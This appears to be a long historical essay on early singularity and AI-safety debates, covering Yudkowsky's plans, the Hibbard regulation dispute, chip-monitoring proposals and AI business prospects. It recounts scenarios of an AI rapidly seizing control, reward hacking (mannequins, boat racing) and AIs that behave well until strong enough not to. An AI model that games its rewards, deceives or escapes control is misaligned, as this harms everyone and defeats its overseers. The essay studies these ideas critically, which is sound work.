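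The war that Yudkowsky feared did not come, so the deadline that ruled out slower methods was wrong. The Singularity Club proposal had modest immediate results in 1998. Another subscriber, Mitchell Porter, responded by starting a mailing list about superintelligence. In *Singularity mailing list*, den Otter (1998) directed people who wanted practical ways to survive the singularity to a list called transtopia.

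### Why it didn't matter who owned it

The argument resumed in the summer of 1999, and More joined it. He didn't think total control was desirable even if he had it, and he expected that superintelligent beings would still gain from cooperation and exchange. Den Otter thought a being that could redesign its own mind would have no need of peers, and Yudkowsky agreed. Like den Otter, though, More preferred enhancing humans, and said he wanted to become something better rather than be replaced by it.

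On 1 August Yudkowsky told them both how he chose his goal. He first imagined the future without himself in it, and the sequence he foresaw was nanotechnological war, then AI, then uploading. AI was the first desirable item, so he was trying to make it come sooner. If uploading had come before AI, he would have favoured uploading. His plan was to "create an SI [superintelligence] and protect it from interference".

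Yudkowsky counted giving the machine orders as interference. He said he would act against anyone who tried either to program human extinction into the first AIs or to insist on human survival at all costs. He would also oppose anyone who tried to install Asimov's Laws, the rules in Isaac Asimov's fiction that require robots to protect and obey people. He didn't think it was his job to decide whether AIs replaced humans or uploaded them. He served "an unspecified that-which-is-right", and he expected a superintelligence to find out what it was. If den Otter became a Power, Yudkowsky would accept den Otter's word on what was right instead.

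The reasoning behind this dated from 1997. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructed it from memory in order to criticise it. He had started from the question of whether life has a meaning, and admitted that he didn't know. But if it has none, he had argued, then every outcome is worth zero and nothing anyone does can make things better or worse. Let *p* be the probability that life has a meaning, and *V* the value of building a superintelligence if it does. The expected gain from building one is then

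*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *pV*

As long as *V* is positive, the gain is positive for any *p* above zero, so one can act as if life is known to be meaningful. *V* seemed to be positive because philosophers had failed to find the meaning of life in 2,500 years, which suggested that the problem needed a greater mind. Yudkowsky answered the objection that the machine might wipe out humanity by arguing that either doing so was right, or nothing was right, in which case building the machine was not wrong.

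The argument depends on the assumption that any mind that worked out what was right would be compelled to do it. He said he hadn't even noticed he was assuming this. But a machine might understand perfectly what people mean by "right" and still pursue something else, just as a person can understand the rules of a religion without following them.

Someone who accepted the assumption had no reason to care who owned the machine. Every superintelligence would discover the same truths and act on them, so one built by IBM would behave like one built by the Chinese army, provided nobody tampered with it. Yudkowsky (2008) recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that he had drawn this conclusion and saw no justifiable conflict of interest between peoples or persons over the intelligence explosion. He found the idea of fighting over it unbearably stupid. Bostrom had thought it mattered enormously who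 the creators were, but on Yudkowsky's view their values were irrelevant, and the only important question was how soon someone would succeed.

Yet this view gave the builder the power to decide for everyone else that the machine should run. In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) described how he hoped this would happen. In his timeline, a future Singularity Institute has invented Planetary Computing Day, a custom of donating computers' spare capacity to charity. The institute asks for the January 2008 donation and announces an AI test in a jargon-filled press release that never mentions the singularity. The program starts on 8 January. At 9 a.m. Eastern time, it begins to rewrite itself wholesale, a change visible only on a screen in one room at the institute. By 10 it has taken over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the basement. By 11 a self-copying machine is spreading invisibly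 through the atmosphere. The singularity occurs across the whole planet at 2 p.m., with "no time to panic".

In this scenario the public supplies the computers without learning what they are for, and five hours pass between the first sign of success and the end of human control. A fast takeoff appealed to Yudkowsky partly because nobody would have time to interfere. But that also meant nobody, including him, would have time to stop a superintelligence if he was wrong about what it would do.

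### The Plan to Singularity

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced to the Extropians a much longer and more practical proposal, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000). He called it an "interventionist timeline", meaning that it explained how to change the future rather than predicting it. The target date was 2010, or preferably 2005. These dates were his estimate of the deadline for developing AI before nanotechnology, which he thought was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He didn't think either was the most likely date for AI.

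He argued that one team could not meet the deadline alone. A mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget, which would spend everything on writing and testing a few simple parts. He compared the task to the growth of the World Wide Web, where small groups designed the basic standards and the rest of the world supplied the content. The work would go through roughly these stages:

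1. Volunteers write Aicore, a basic AI architecture with some general ability to reason. It is open source, so anyone can read, use and improve the code, as with the operating system Linux. A new programming language called Flare, also designed to suit AI, develops alongside it.
2. Companies use Aicore to sell tools that help programmers find mistakes and build software more cheaply. As the business grows, more people have a reason to improve the AI.
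3. Copies of the AI exchange what they have learned through a shared online pool. For example, a word processor that discovers a useful habit can pass it on to others.
4. The AI becomes able to translate between programming languages and ordinary machine code, and so can understand and optimise its own program.
5. The nonprofit Singularity Institute funds a final project that turns the best version of Aicore into a seed AI. The institute runs this "Last Program" on rented supercomputers.

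Yudkowsky chose programming tools because he considered source code the natural environment for an AI. People have a visual cortex for processing images but nothing similar for code, so he compared a programmer to a blind painter working pixel by pixel. He avoided promising to replace human experts, a promise AI companies had repeatedly failed to keep. By his figures, information technology made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so tools that saved even a moderate amount would attract customers. Each improvement in an AI's understanding of code would also be a step towards an AI that could rewrite itself.

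Much of this existed only in notes. Yudkowsky admitted that describing Flare before finishing its design was "aggravated vaporware", and he had an idea for Aicore's first version but no design yet. The only existing program he offered as an example of a seed AI was Lenat's EURISKO, whose source code was unavailable. He gave a reasonable explanation of how an industry might help to build a mind, but little evidence that its products could be combined into one.

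Under the plan, control would have started with many people and ended with few. Anyone could have copied Aicore, sold products based on it or tried to finish a seed AI first. Yudkowsky didn't worry much about rivals; he thought anyone bright enough to build part of Aicore without his help could also work out what to do with it. He also believed that a superintelligence would find the right goals by itself, which makes his confidence easier to understand. He worried more about everyone having AI before the singularity. He thought this might be nearly as bad as nanotechnology and recommended doing nothing to hasten it.

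He expected the institute to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people. Foundations might fund it at first, and Silicon Valley millionaires later. He did not count on small donors, since even organisations that sought them typically got 80 per cent of their money from a few large donors.

He was open about the code but hoped that most people would pay little attention to its purpose. He wrote that the easiest path required politicians not to interfere, and supercomputer companies either to believe in the project or to turn "a blind eye" when the time came. He doubted that this path was possible, because the idea of the singularity was too powerful to stay within a small group of enthusiasts. If it did spread, he expected a substantial part of the population to react badly.

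He therefore advised supporters to oppose attempts to regulate AI development and to be ready to evade the rules if those attempts succeeded. He thought a complete ban was unlikely in the United States, but that certain laws might force the project to move to Australia or even China, so it should keep copies of its materials in several countries. If necessary, it could continue in secret, with anonymous programmers submitting encrypted code. He had already dropped the idea of running the final program across the internet, mainly because that would have made it a tempting target for legislators and protesters. A few years later he argued about regulation with the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who wanted governments to oversee AI.

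Yudkowsky took law seriously as an obstacle even though he expected the last stage to take hours. A legislature could still do a great deal during the five or ten years when thousands of people were building and selling the parts. The more people the plan needed, the longer and more visible that period would be.

### A small private team

Yudkowsky preferred an open-source industry for less than a year. After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, he put a note at the top of the plan calling much of it obsolete. In the note, which appears in a version last changed in April 2001, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source, and that the technological timeline had been reduced to three stages of a seed AI that a "private research team" would design.

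The reason he gave was that his understanding of seed AI had improved, and it now seemed possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. He referred readers to the second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* for the details. According to Timelines, he had rushed that version out on 18 May 2000 for a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. The old plan would remain as a fallback if the problem turned out to be harder.

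Nobody had tested the new cost estimate by building anything, but it had large consequences for who would control the work. The final project had always belonged to the institute. Under the January plan, though, a programmer in Brazil could have read the code for the core, built a business on it or started a competing version if she disliked the institute's direction. Under the new strategy, the earlier stages belonged to the institute too, and she could only donate. A small team also gave governments less to regulate, though Yudkowsky didn't mention that as a reason.

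In 2001 the institute became a tax-exempt charity. The announcement, preserved in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, described its long-term purpose as designing, developing and teaching the seed AI that would become "the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence". American law bars such a charity from paying its profits to owners, so investors could not buy a stake in the project, but the public had no vote on what it built either. By then, Yudkowsky thought a few researchers, supported by a few donors, should build superintelligence.

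The lower estimate also created a problem that he didn't discuss in the note. If one small private team could build a seed AI, so could others, including some with worse intentions or less care. A group that needed fewer resources could more easily work alone, but it would be less sure of finishing first. Whether that uncertainty mattered depended on whether Yudkowsky was right that every superintelligence would turn out well.

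### How he stopped believing in automatic benevolence

Yudkowsky gave up that belief gradually, between about 2000 and 2003. Most of what is known about the change comes from blog posts he wrote in 2008, and he warned that he wasn't sure of the order of events or even the years.

Yudkowsky recalled in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that his first doubt came in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning. For those people, the second term in the formula above was no longer zero, because they would lose something they wanted if the machine killed them. The thought brought back the conflict of interest he believed he had eliminated, although he could have replied that no preference deserves respect in a meaningless world. People who wanted to live whether or not life had meaning had a motive to oppose his project and support one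 that would respect their wish.

Yudkowsky justified spending time on the problem by thinking of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute's work and would probably prefer not to die. He felt that someone who helped him out of altruism should not have reason to regret it. So he began to work on a fallback morality that programmers would have to specify and build into the AI in case it found no morality by itself. This became his work on Friendly AI. It started as a precaution, and he still thought his original view was probably right. He later recalled that he felt as much urgency as before and still meant the institute to start coding as soon as it had enough money.

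Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that the final break came through a science-fiction story he never finished. In 2002 he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection. The story added an imaginary physical effect that forced particular outcomes to happen without any thinking or evolution. With this third example, he saw that each was an "optimization process", which pushes the future into a narrow set of possibilities. Such a process needs a way to predict the results of its actions and a measure of which results are better, and that measure can be anything.

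A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search looks for the best way to lose. More computing power will make the program better at losing, but will never change its goal to winning. Yudkowsky concluded that intelligence in general works like this, and that a superintelligence could steer the future towards any goal. He now saw that his 1997 design would "definitely" have wiped out humanity, roughly by converting everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

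Yudkowsky probably reached this conclusion in late 2002 or 2003. One commenter on the post remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier. Another, discussing *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), dated to "late 2002" Yudkowsky's realisation that building a Friendly AI was harder and more dangerous than he had thought. The private team therefore came before his full change of mind. People later often defended closed development as the safer choice, but Yudkowsky had adopted it because he thought it would be enough.

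If a superintelligence will pursue whatever goals its design contains, it matters a great deal who designs it and how well. Yudkowsky later proposed a way of choosing the goals, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, to keep the designers from simply imposing their own. Before then, he became more sympathetic to enhancing humans. In December 2002, in a message that the same reader quoted, he said he would like to see research organisations pursue it, and offered his own ideas to anyone willing to spend at least $100 million a year. Neither he nor den Otter, whose club had needed similar funding four years earlier, found such a backer.

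In the 2008 discussion Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, argued that building a Friendly AI would take longer than building the first powerful one. He said a group that insisted on Friendliness would probably lose the race, and its work would then be unlikely to affect humanity's future. Yudkowsky answered that a researcher who kept watching rivals and the clock would never see what the problem required. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that finishing sooner was pointless if the plan didn't lead to a good outcome.

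Nesov's point is a good reason for a careful group to stay careful, but it doesn't answer Legg's question of what happens when somebody else is careless first. A safe design finished a month late is useless after a hard takeoff, though the leading project might still adopt it during a slower one. The institute had partly prepared for this in 2001, when it announced that it was beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects". That would help only if the other projects listened before their own systems took off.

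## Should governments regulate it? Bill Hibbard and the Singularity Institute, 2003-2006

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin-Madison thought the Singularity Institute would never persuade the developers who mattered most to make their AIs Friendly, and that governments would have to compel them. On 9 May 2003 he sent a critique of the Institute's guidelines to two mailing lists, SL4 and one about artificial general intelligence. The argument lasted three weeks, and Hibbard had drafted a law by the end of it.

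### Who would choose the machine's values

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, accused the Institute of a "fundamental error" in ignoring politics. He expected individual researchers to make the breakthroughs, and expected many of them to want AI to benefit everyone. But the most powerful AIs would run on computers costing $5 billion, which only wealthy organisations could buy. Corporations would give their AIs the goal of profit, and governments would give theirs the goal of political and military power. The researchers couldn't prevent this, because their ideas would either be public or belong to whoever had paid for them. A government might also seize the work, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s.

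He proposed a public movement, like those for consumer safety and the environment, to push elected governments to set up an agency that would monitor AI development and enforce rules. Most of his other points were technical, but he supported the same argument by noting that the guidelines did not define words such as "good", "valid" and "mistaken", so a wealthy organisation could claim to follow them while defining the words to suit itself.

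Hibbard was right about the computers, since the largest AI data centres of the 2020s cost billions of dollars and a few companies own most of them. He also expected the dangerous AIs to be those that could form close personal relations with huge numbers of people, which is a fair description of what popular chatbots can now do.

### Why the Institute expected bad laws

Hibbard was attacking a position Yudkowsky had taken in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Yudkowsky expected that any attempt to get Congress to regulate AI would end in "completely unworkable" rules. He thought people imagined that AIs had a natural desire for dominance, so they would demand unbreakable restraints such as Asimov's Laws. They would then see the most important features of his design, including the AI's ability to modify itself, as loopholes.

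Yudkowsky doubted that a board of experts would do better. If ten projects lead the field and the board understands safety better than only one of them, it can improve that project only by forcing inferior ideas on the other nine. He preferred to trust that the brightest researchers would have the most advanced projects. His argument is weaker if one careless project can kill everyone, as he believed by 2003. Correcting the worst project might then justify hindering the others, unless the board's ideas made them dangerous too.

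Yudkowsky's best argument was that an inspector could confirm that an AI had certain listed features, but not that its programmers had been honest with themselves when they explained their motives to it. He compared a law on Friendliness to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, which divides a program into self-contained parts. A programmer who understands the idea will try to do it without a law, while one who doesn't can only produce code that looks modular. He concluded that nobody could write a law that a court could objectively apply and that would also guarantee a Friendly AI.

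In his reply to Hibbard on 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky denied that the choice of an AI's values was a political problem. "There is nothing to fight over," he wrote. He argued that few people wanted to destroy the world, and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. People who fought over an AI's values were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide", because anyone who didn't know how to give an AI a chosen set of values would get a machine that did something else. Someone who had that knowledge could give the AI values that fairly represented the whole species.

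Hibbard worried that people who succeeded in building advanced AI might use it for profit or power, while Yudkowsky worried that they would fail to make it friendly. Yudkowsky argued that a person with the understanding needed to build a Friendly AI would not use it for something "so small and mean" as profit or power. That was a guess about character, and Hibbard had already written that history showed the danger of trusting individuals' good intentions.

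In the same message Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but for a different reason. He argued that with enough computing power, people who didn't understand what they were doing might "brute-force" an AI into existence, but they could not produce Friendliness that way. He did not propose a policy based on this in 2003, although a government can count and inspect large computers much more easily than it can judge a theory of Friendliness.

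### Prohibit, allow or regulate

By 26 May the discussion had split into many threads, and Hibbard answered them in one long message. He saw three possible policies. Governments could prohibit AI, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged in *Wired* in 2000. They could allow it without regulation, which Hibbard took to be the view of the Institute and most of SL4. Or they could allow it but regulate it.

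He rejected prohibition as politically unlikely and technically impossible. People would want the wealth and freedom from work that AI offered, and they would struggle to agree on where to stop. As the technology matured, outlaw projects would get easier, until the only way to prevent them was to halt technological progress worldwide. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. Even if most nations banned AI, he had argued, Moore's law would bring it within reach of the nations that refused, then of factions, and finally of "a lone hacker in a basement". He wanted to see people get rid of nuclear weapons, as a test case, before they claimed they could turn the whole planet away from computing.

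Hibbard thought that unregulated AI was politically impossible too. Once machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, voters would no more accept it than unregulated nuclear power. He also put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation "close to 1.0", but gave no calculation. He reasoned that even well-meaning institutions might cut corners on safety for mildly selfish motives, and that one of their systems would probably be the first to take off.

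Hibbard settled on regulation, which he called the best of several bad choices. The most serious objection he listed was that rules would slow the projects that obeyed them and let an outlaw finish first. He replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while law-abiding projects could get help from the state. He could imagine a frightened public paying for a safety project on roughly the scale of the American federal budget, then about $2.3 trillion a year. He had less to say about countries that refused to regulate. He hoped that the number of dictatorships would fall and that the democracies, being richer, would finish first.

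The claim that outlaws would defeat a ban but not regulation looks inconsistent. Hibbard could reply that a ban would have to last forever, whereas his rules needed to last only until someone built a safe superintelligence. A well-funded legal project would also attract designers who might otherwise work for outlaws. But this reply works only if the legal project builds superintelligence first and its AI is safe.

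### "Name one specific regulation"

Also on 26 May, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one specific regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that he believed would make a safe singularity more likely if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said every advocate of regulation so far had failed this challenge. The standard was lower than the one he had set in 2001, since a rule can improve the odds without guaranteeing a safe outcome.

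He added that he had never heard anyone propose a specific rule. Eugene Leitl had come fairly close to doing so on the Extropians list in October 2000, when he called for temporary, enforceable limits on AI with roughly human ability or more. He would have allowed machines as clever as an insect, a rodent or even a chimpanzee, but only with restricted computing power and in tamper-proof packaging, perhaps a shell of thermite, which burns hot enough to melt steel.

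Hibbard replied on 29 May with a proposal he called his "initial crack". It would require any machine that learned, and that could perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second, to have human happiness as its only initial "reinforcement value", the thing it learned to increase. Experts in human behaviour would train a separate program to measure happiness from people's faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that *N* should be about 10¹⁵. Most weather models would be exempt because they don't learn, and other harmless programs could apply for exemptions.

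He offered two ways to enforce this. Under the strict version, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines, perhaps with several competing designs. Under the looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors inside their design teams, and the designers would have to prove they were complying. In both cases the national academies of science and engineering would oversee the reviews.

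Hibbard proposed finding illegal projects by monitoring computers and experts. "Computing chips are widely available, but chip factories aren't," he wrote. Manufacturers could therefore build a control into every chip above a certain power. A chip that detected it was part of a large cluster working on a single problem would stop unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. He suggested setting the limit for each chip at a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of *N*, so that an outlaw using uncontrolled chips would need at least a thousand of them. Police could recruit informers, since people on secret projects take bribes and quarrel. Treaties would ban military use of these machines and create inspectorates like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes.

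Hibbard admitted that he had no experience of politics or law enforcement, and listed events that could make the scheme fail. A new technology might let anyone with $100 million buy a computer far beyond the limit. Or a small project might reach human-level intelligence with 10¹¹ operations per second, one ten-thousandth of *N*.

The fixed number would have been a problem even without such surprises. Hibbard's example of the kind of facility where machine intelligence would probably first appear ran at 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, 25 times too slow for his rule to cover it. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used to train AI, so a single chip now reaches his limit for a whole machine. Regulators would have had to keep changing the number and decide each time whether better algorithms meant it should go up or down.

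### Happiness and tiny mannequins

Yudkowsky attacked the happiness rule the same day. He argued that an AI could satisfy it with "euphoride", an imaginary drug that makes people blissful. The AI could also replace humanity with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" whose faces the program would classify as happy. The design would seem to work, he said, as long as the AI was too weak to do this or calculated that it would lose a fight.

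Hibbard answered on 30 May that only a crude system would behave like that. He argued that an intelligent one would model the world and learn that long-term happiness comes from family, friends, freedom and useful work. He compared it to a baby, who first loves its mother for warmth and milk and later for much richer reasons. He wrote that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but that he had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

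His reply confuses what an AI knows with what it wants. A machine with a good model of the world would know that the mannequins weren't happy, but under the draft rule it would seek signs of happiness, and mannequins might supply more of them. Hibbard wanted his wife herself to be happy, so a recording was no use to him. In 2016 OpenAI described a simple version of the problem. Its researchers had trained an AI to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to drive in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race.

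Hibbard still defended his general approach in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006). He complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means, with one kind of neural network. In *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012), he conceded that there were problems with agents that pursue rewards sent to them from outside, but said other ways of defining an AI's goals could avoid them.

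The flaw in the 2003 draft was worse because the draft was a proposed law. It would have required every large project to use the same faulty design, much as Yudkowsky had predicted in 2001, when developers might otherwise have tried different ones. But the controls on chips did not depend on the happiness rule, and Yudkowsky did not criticise them in the passages of his reply that Hibbard preserved.

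Yudkowsky did criticise the people who would vote on the rule. He wrote that Congress was "not capable of understanding how little it knows", and that democracy gave people faith in their decisions without making them right. Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, had already objected to trusting the public, saying that most Americans believed in demons and couldn't find Iraq on a map. Hibbard thanked Yudkowsky for his honesty and said everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute. He later compared the Institute's attitude to that of the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s, who he said claimed to serve humanity but despised ordinary people.

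Atkins's point is a reason not to let voters design an AI, which Hibbard hadn't proposed. Hibbard had already compared AI with nuclear power, where officials check the designs and the public can decide to stop building reactors. Voters can insist that reactors be evaluated even though few of them could do it themselves. Yudkowsky's objection was harder to answer, because reactor inspectors have an established science to apply, while in 2003 nobody knew how to tell whether an AI was safe.

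### Did they really disagree about speed?

On 23 May Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Novamente, suggested that the main difference between the two sides was how fast they expected AI to take off. If true AI arrived gradually, in a soft takeoff, governments could regulate it and other researchers could review it, but a hard takeoff would not offer those safeguards. Goertzel thought Hibbard was mostly exploring the soft case and the Institute the hard one. He expected something in between.

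Hibbard partly agreed. He expected intelligence to rise very quickly, but only after "a sort of soft takeoff". He thought the first intelligent machines could be decades away, because nobody was making progress on connecting words to experience. He argued that a machine couldn't reason properly about horses until it connected the word "horse" to the sight, sound, smell and touch of one. The singularity would then take years or decades more, since even a very intelligent mind needs long experience before it can make good judgements. He also thought any secret project would probably come to light, because the United States was an open society with plenty of whistle-blowers.

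Hibbard's plan depended on this slow start. He thought regulation would do harm while AI research was still far from real intelligence, and he relied on the first intelligent machines to frighten the public into demanding regulation. In a hard takeoff, his plan would start too late, and he conceded that regulation would be pointless for anyone who expected events to move that fast.

Yudkowsky's message of 10 May also gives Goertzel some support. Yudkowsky wrote that he was concerned with AIs that "go FOOM, as in a hard takeoff". He wasn't worried about programs that had large social effects but couldn't rapidly improve themselves, and he was willing to leave some of the disputes over them to ordinary politics.

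But Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard was making, and rejected all of them. Only one, that there would be no hard takeoff, was directly about speed. The others included the beliefs that anyone could give an AI whatever morals they liked, and that government workers could look at a design and tell whether it was safe. An inspector would not learn to recognise a safe mind just by having twenty more years, and the mannequins would be just as fatal after a slow takeoff as after a fast one. Hibbard was surprised that Yudkowsky thought he had ruled out a hard takeoff, and asked, "Where did this come from?" His fear of selfish owners didn't depend on a slow takeoff either, since a company that controlled a superintelligence within a week would face even fewer people able to resist it.

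Goertzel had therefore explained when each of them thought a government could usefully act, but not whom they trusted. They could have kept disagreeing about whom to trust even if they had agreed on the timing.

### The Stanford summit

The argument resumed in 2006, when the Institute and Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program organised a public Singularity Summit for 13 May. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, urged the Extropians to book quickly. Three days before the event, Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that no speaker seemed likely to argue for regulating intelligent machines. He thought Bostrom might, but knew of nothing Bostrom had written in favour of it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil supported rules for biotechnology and nanotechnology but thought a greater intelligence would always get round measures devised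 by a lesser one. Hibbard's answer was to design AIs that did not want to harm people.

A reader suggested that Hibbard send in questions. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Institute meant to build AI before anyone else and have it "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design except through government?

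This was a difficult question for the Institute. In 2001 Yudkowsky had preferred informal pressure on developers to formal rules, and the *Plan to Singularity* had advised supporters to be ready to evade regulation. Informal pressure can influence people who are willing to listen, but someone has to be able to stop those who aren't. If no government could do it, the obvious remaining candidate was the first superintelligence. Hibbard believed the Institute intended the superintelligence to take that role, though he thought this very unlikely to happen.

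James Hughes, who directed the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and was Hibbard's preferred speaker, agreed that the subject had received too little attention. He wanted supporters of technology to propose moderate rules before others called for a complete ban. These rules would reduce the risk of hostile uses and of runaway AI, and help ensure that "we are allowed to proceed". Hibbard wanted regulation mainly to make AI serve everyone, while Hughes also wanted it to keep AI legal.

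Hughes's argument applies at any speed of takeoff, because the public could demand a ban long before any machine reached human level. But moderate rules protect a technology from a ban only while people trust the rules. A serious accident that the rules failed to prevent would strengthen the case for a ban.

### Yudkowsky asks governments to halt AI

By 2012 the Institute was less sure that governments should stay out. In his dialogue with Hibbard, Muehlhauser, then its executive director, wanted to slow down research that made AI more capable. One of his ideas was to get machine superintelligence "treated as a weapon of mass destruction", though he warned that this might start an arms race. Hibbard now thought slowing AI down was impossible, because companies, investors, politicians and armies had strong reasons to speed it up. He still feared an AI that served "its wealthy and powerful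 human masters" more than one that nobody controlled.

Academic writers also took up the subject but did not meet Yudkowsky's challenge. The Alignment Forum entry *regulation and ai risk* describes several proposals as vague on details. Yampolskiy and Fox suggested in 2012 that review boards should assess AI projects, as they do for medical research. McGinnis had argued in 2010 that governments should fund safe projects instead of regulating, partly because of the risk of an arms race. In 2015 Kaushal and Nolan repeated the old objection that a project willing to break the rules would move faster.

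Yudkowsky then proposed a regulation himself. In a March 2023 article for *Time*, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would shut down the large computer clusters, track every advanced AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a system, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He wrote that they should also be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

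The Institute, by then called MIRI, also began to address the legislature that Yudkowsky had once dismissed. *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* warned the United States Senate that a growing number of researchers expected human-level AI within a decade, and that progress would continue past that level.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggested making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is about eight times the limit proposed 22 years earlier by Yudkowsky's opponent Hibbard, whose guess for *N* was 10¹⁵.

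MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty later that year. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100s. The largest cluster that could go unregistered would need about two years at full speed to reach the training limit.

These proposals resemble the half of Hibbard's draft that Yudkowsky did not criticize. They rely on the scarcity of chip factories, which is even greater now that one company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. They also fit Yudkowsky's 2003 comments about people brute-forcing an AI they didn't understand. Developers today rely mainly on computing power to train very large neural networks whose inner workings they only partly understand.

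Yudkowsky had not adopted Hibbard's view of officials, however. Hibbard wanted them to inspect an AI's values, while a halt requires them to count chips and find buildings that use a lot of electricity, without anyone having to recognise a safe mind. Yudkowsky still expected a dangerously fast takeoff, but he now used it as a reason for governments to act before anyone built human-level AI. That makes it hard to believe that speed was his reason for opposing regulation in 2003.

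His old objections to a ban still apply to his own proposal. The nuclear test case he set in 2001 remains unmet, no state has agreed to a halt, and any gain in efficiency lets a smaller hidden cluster do the same work. The falling ceiling responds to the last problem but doesn't solve it, because regulators would have to know about the efficiency gains, including secret ones.

### How today's laws would meet the challenge

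Governments have meanwhile passed more ordinary rules. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the amount at which MIRI's treaty would ban training. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

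The Act clearly meets the first part of Yudkowsky's challenge, since it is specific and a government can enforce it. It avoids the mistake in Hibbard's draft because it doesn't prescribe what goals an AI should have. It is harder to judge whether the Act makes a safe outcome more likely. It should help when a company would otherwise have skipped a test that finds a real fault, but it would do little about the case that worried Yudkowsky most, an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. And because the duties cover models that companies place on the European market, they might never apply to a system that took off inside a laboratory before its release.

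California chose a lighter approach in a law that took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employees who reveal serious dangers, which gives some legal support to the whistle-blowers Hibbard was counting on. But each company writes its own plan, so a careless company can write a poor plan and still comply fully. Under an audit law such as Illinois's, an outside auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but would need a reliable theory of AI safety to tell whether they were the right tests. Yudkowsky described the same difficulty with modular code.

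The laws also depend on officials having time to react. California normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Either deadline would be soon enough in a takeoff lasting twenty years, but in one lasting a week, a 15-day report could arrive eight days after the takeoff ended, and even a 24-hour report would leave officials only six days to understand the danger and stop it.

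## Can a company build and sell it? A2I2 and Novamente, 2004-2012

Like regulators, companies that hope to profit from AI need time. They have to finish a product, find customers and earn back what they have spent before a takeoff transforms the economy. In December 2004, Justin Corwin tried to work out on the SL4 list whether AI companies would have that time.

Corwin wrote as a researcher at Adaptive A.I. Inc. (A2I2), which Peter Voss had formed in 2001. Voss had already listed a software company on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange and sold it. A2I2 was working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn many kinds of task instead of performing only one. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss described generality as a scale from animals' inherited, fixed responses to the flexible learning of the cleverest animals and beyond. A2I2 began near the bottom of this scale,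 with what Corwin called "low animal intelligence".

### What a return on AI presupposes

Investors and relatives kept asking Corwin what AI was good for. He believed that even weak AI would amount to a whole new industry, but he found a conservative estimate of its economic effects "nearly impossible" to produce. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, quoted his reasons at length while replying to them. An estimate would have to assume three things:

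1. AI affects the economy before it changes everything else.
2. AI development has a stable period, long enough for people to judge AI products in ordinary economic terms.
3. The developers have a privileged position that lets them profit from what they have built.

Corwin thought the first was quite possible, since AI would take time to develop and to run. He set a low standard for what counted as an economic effect. If everyone with money spent it in the final week on whatever might avert the apocalypse, he wrote, the resulting inflation would count.

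He called the second assumption "very tricky". He saw no reason why a machine with a different design should stop at human level, as people often supposed it would. It might get stuck at the level of a mouse or a dolphin, or so far above us that we couldn't measure it. He thought a shortage of computing power might hold AI back for a few years, which would be long enough for a business.

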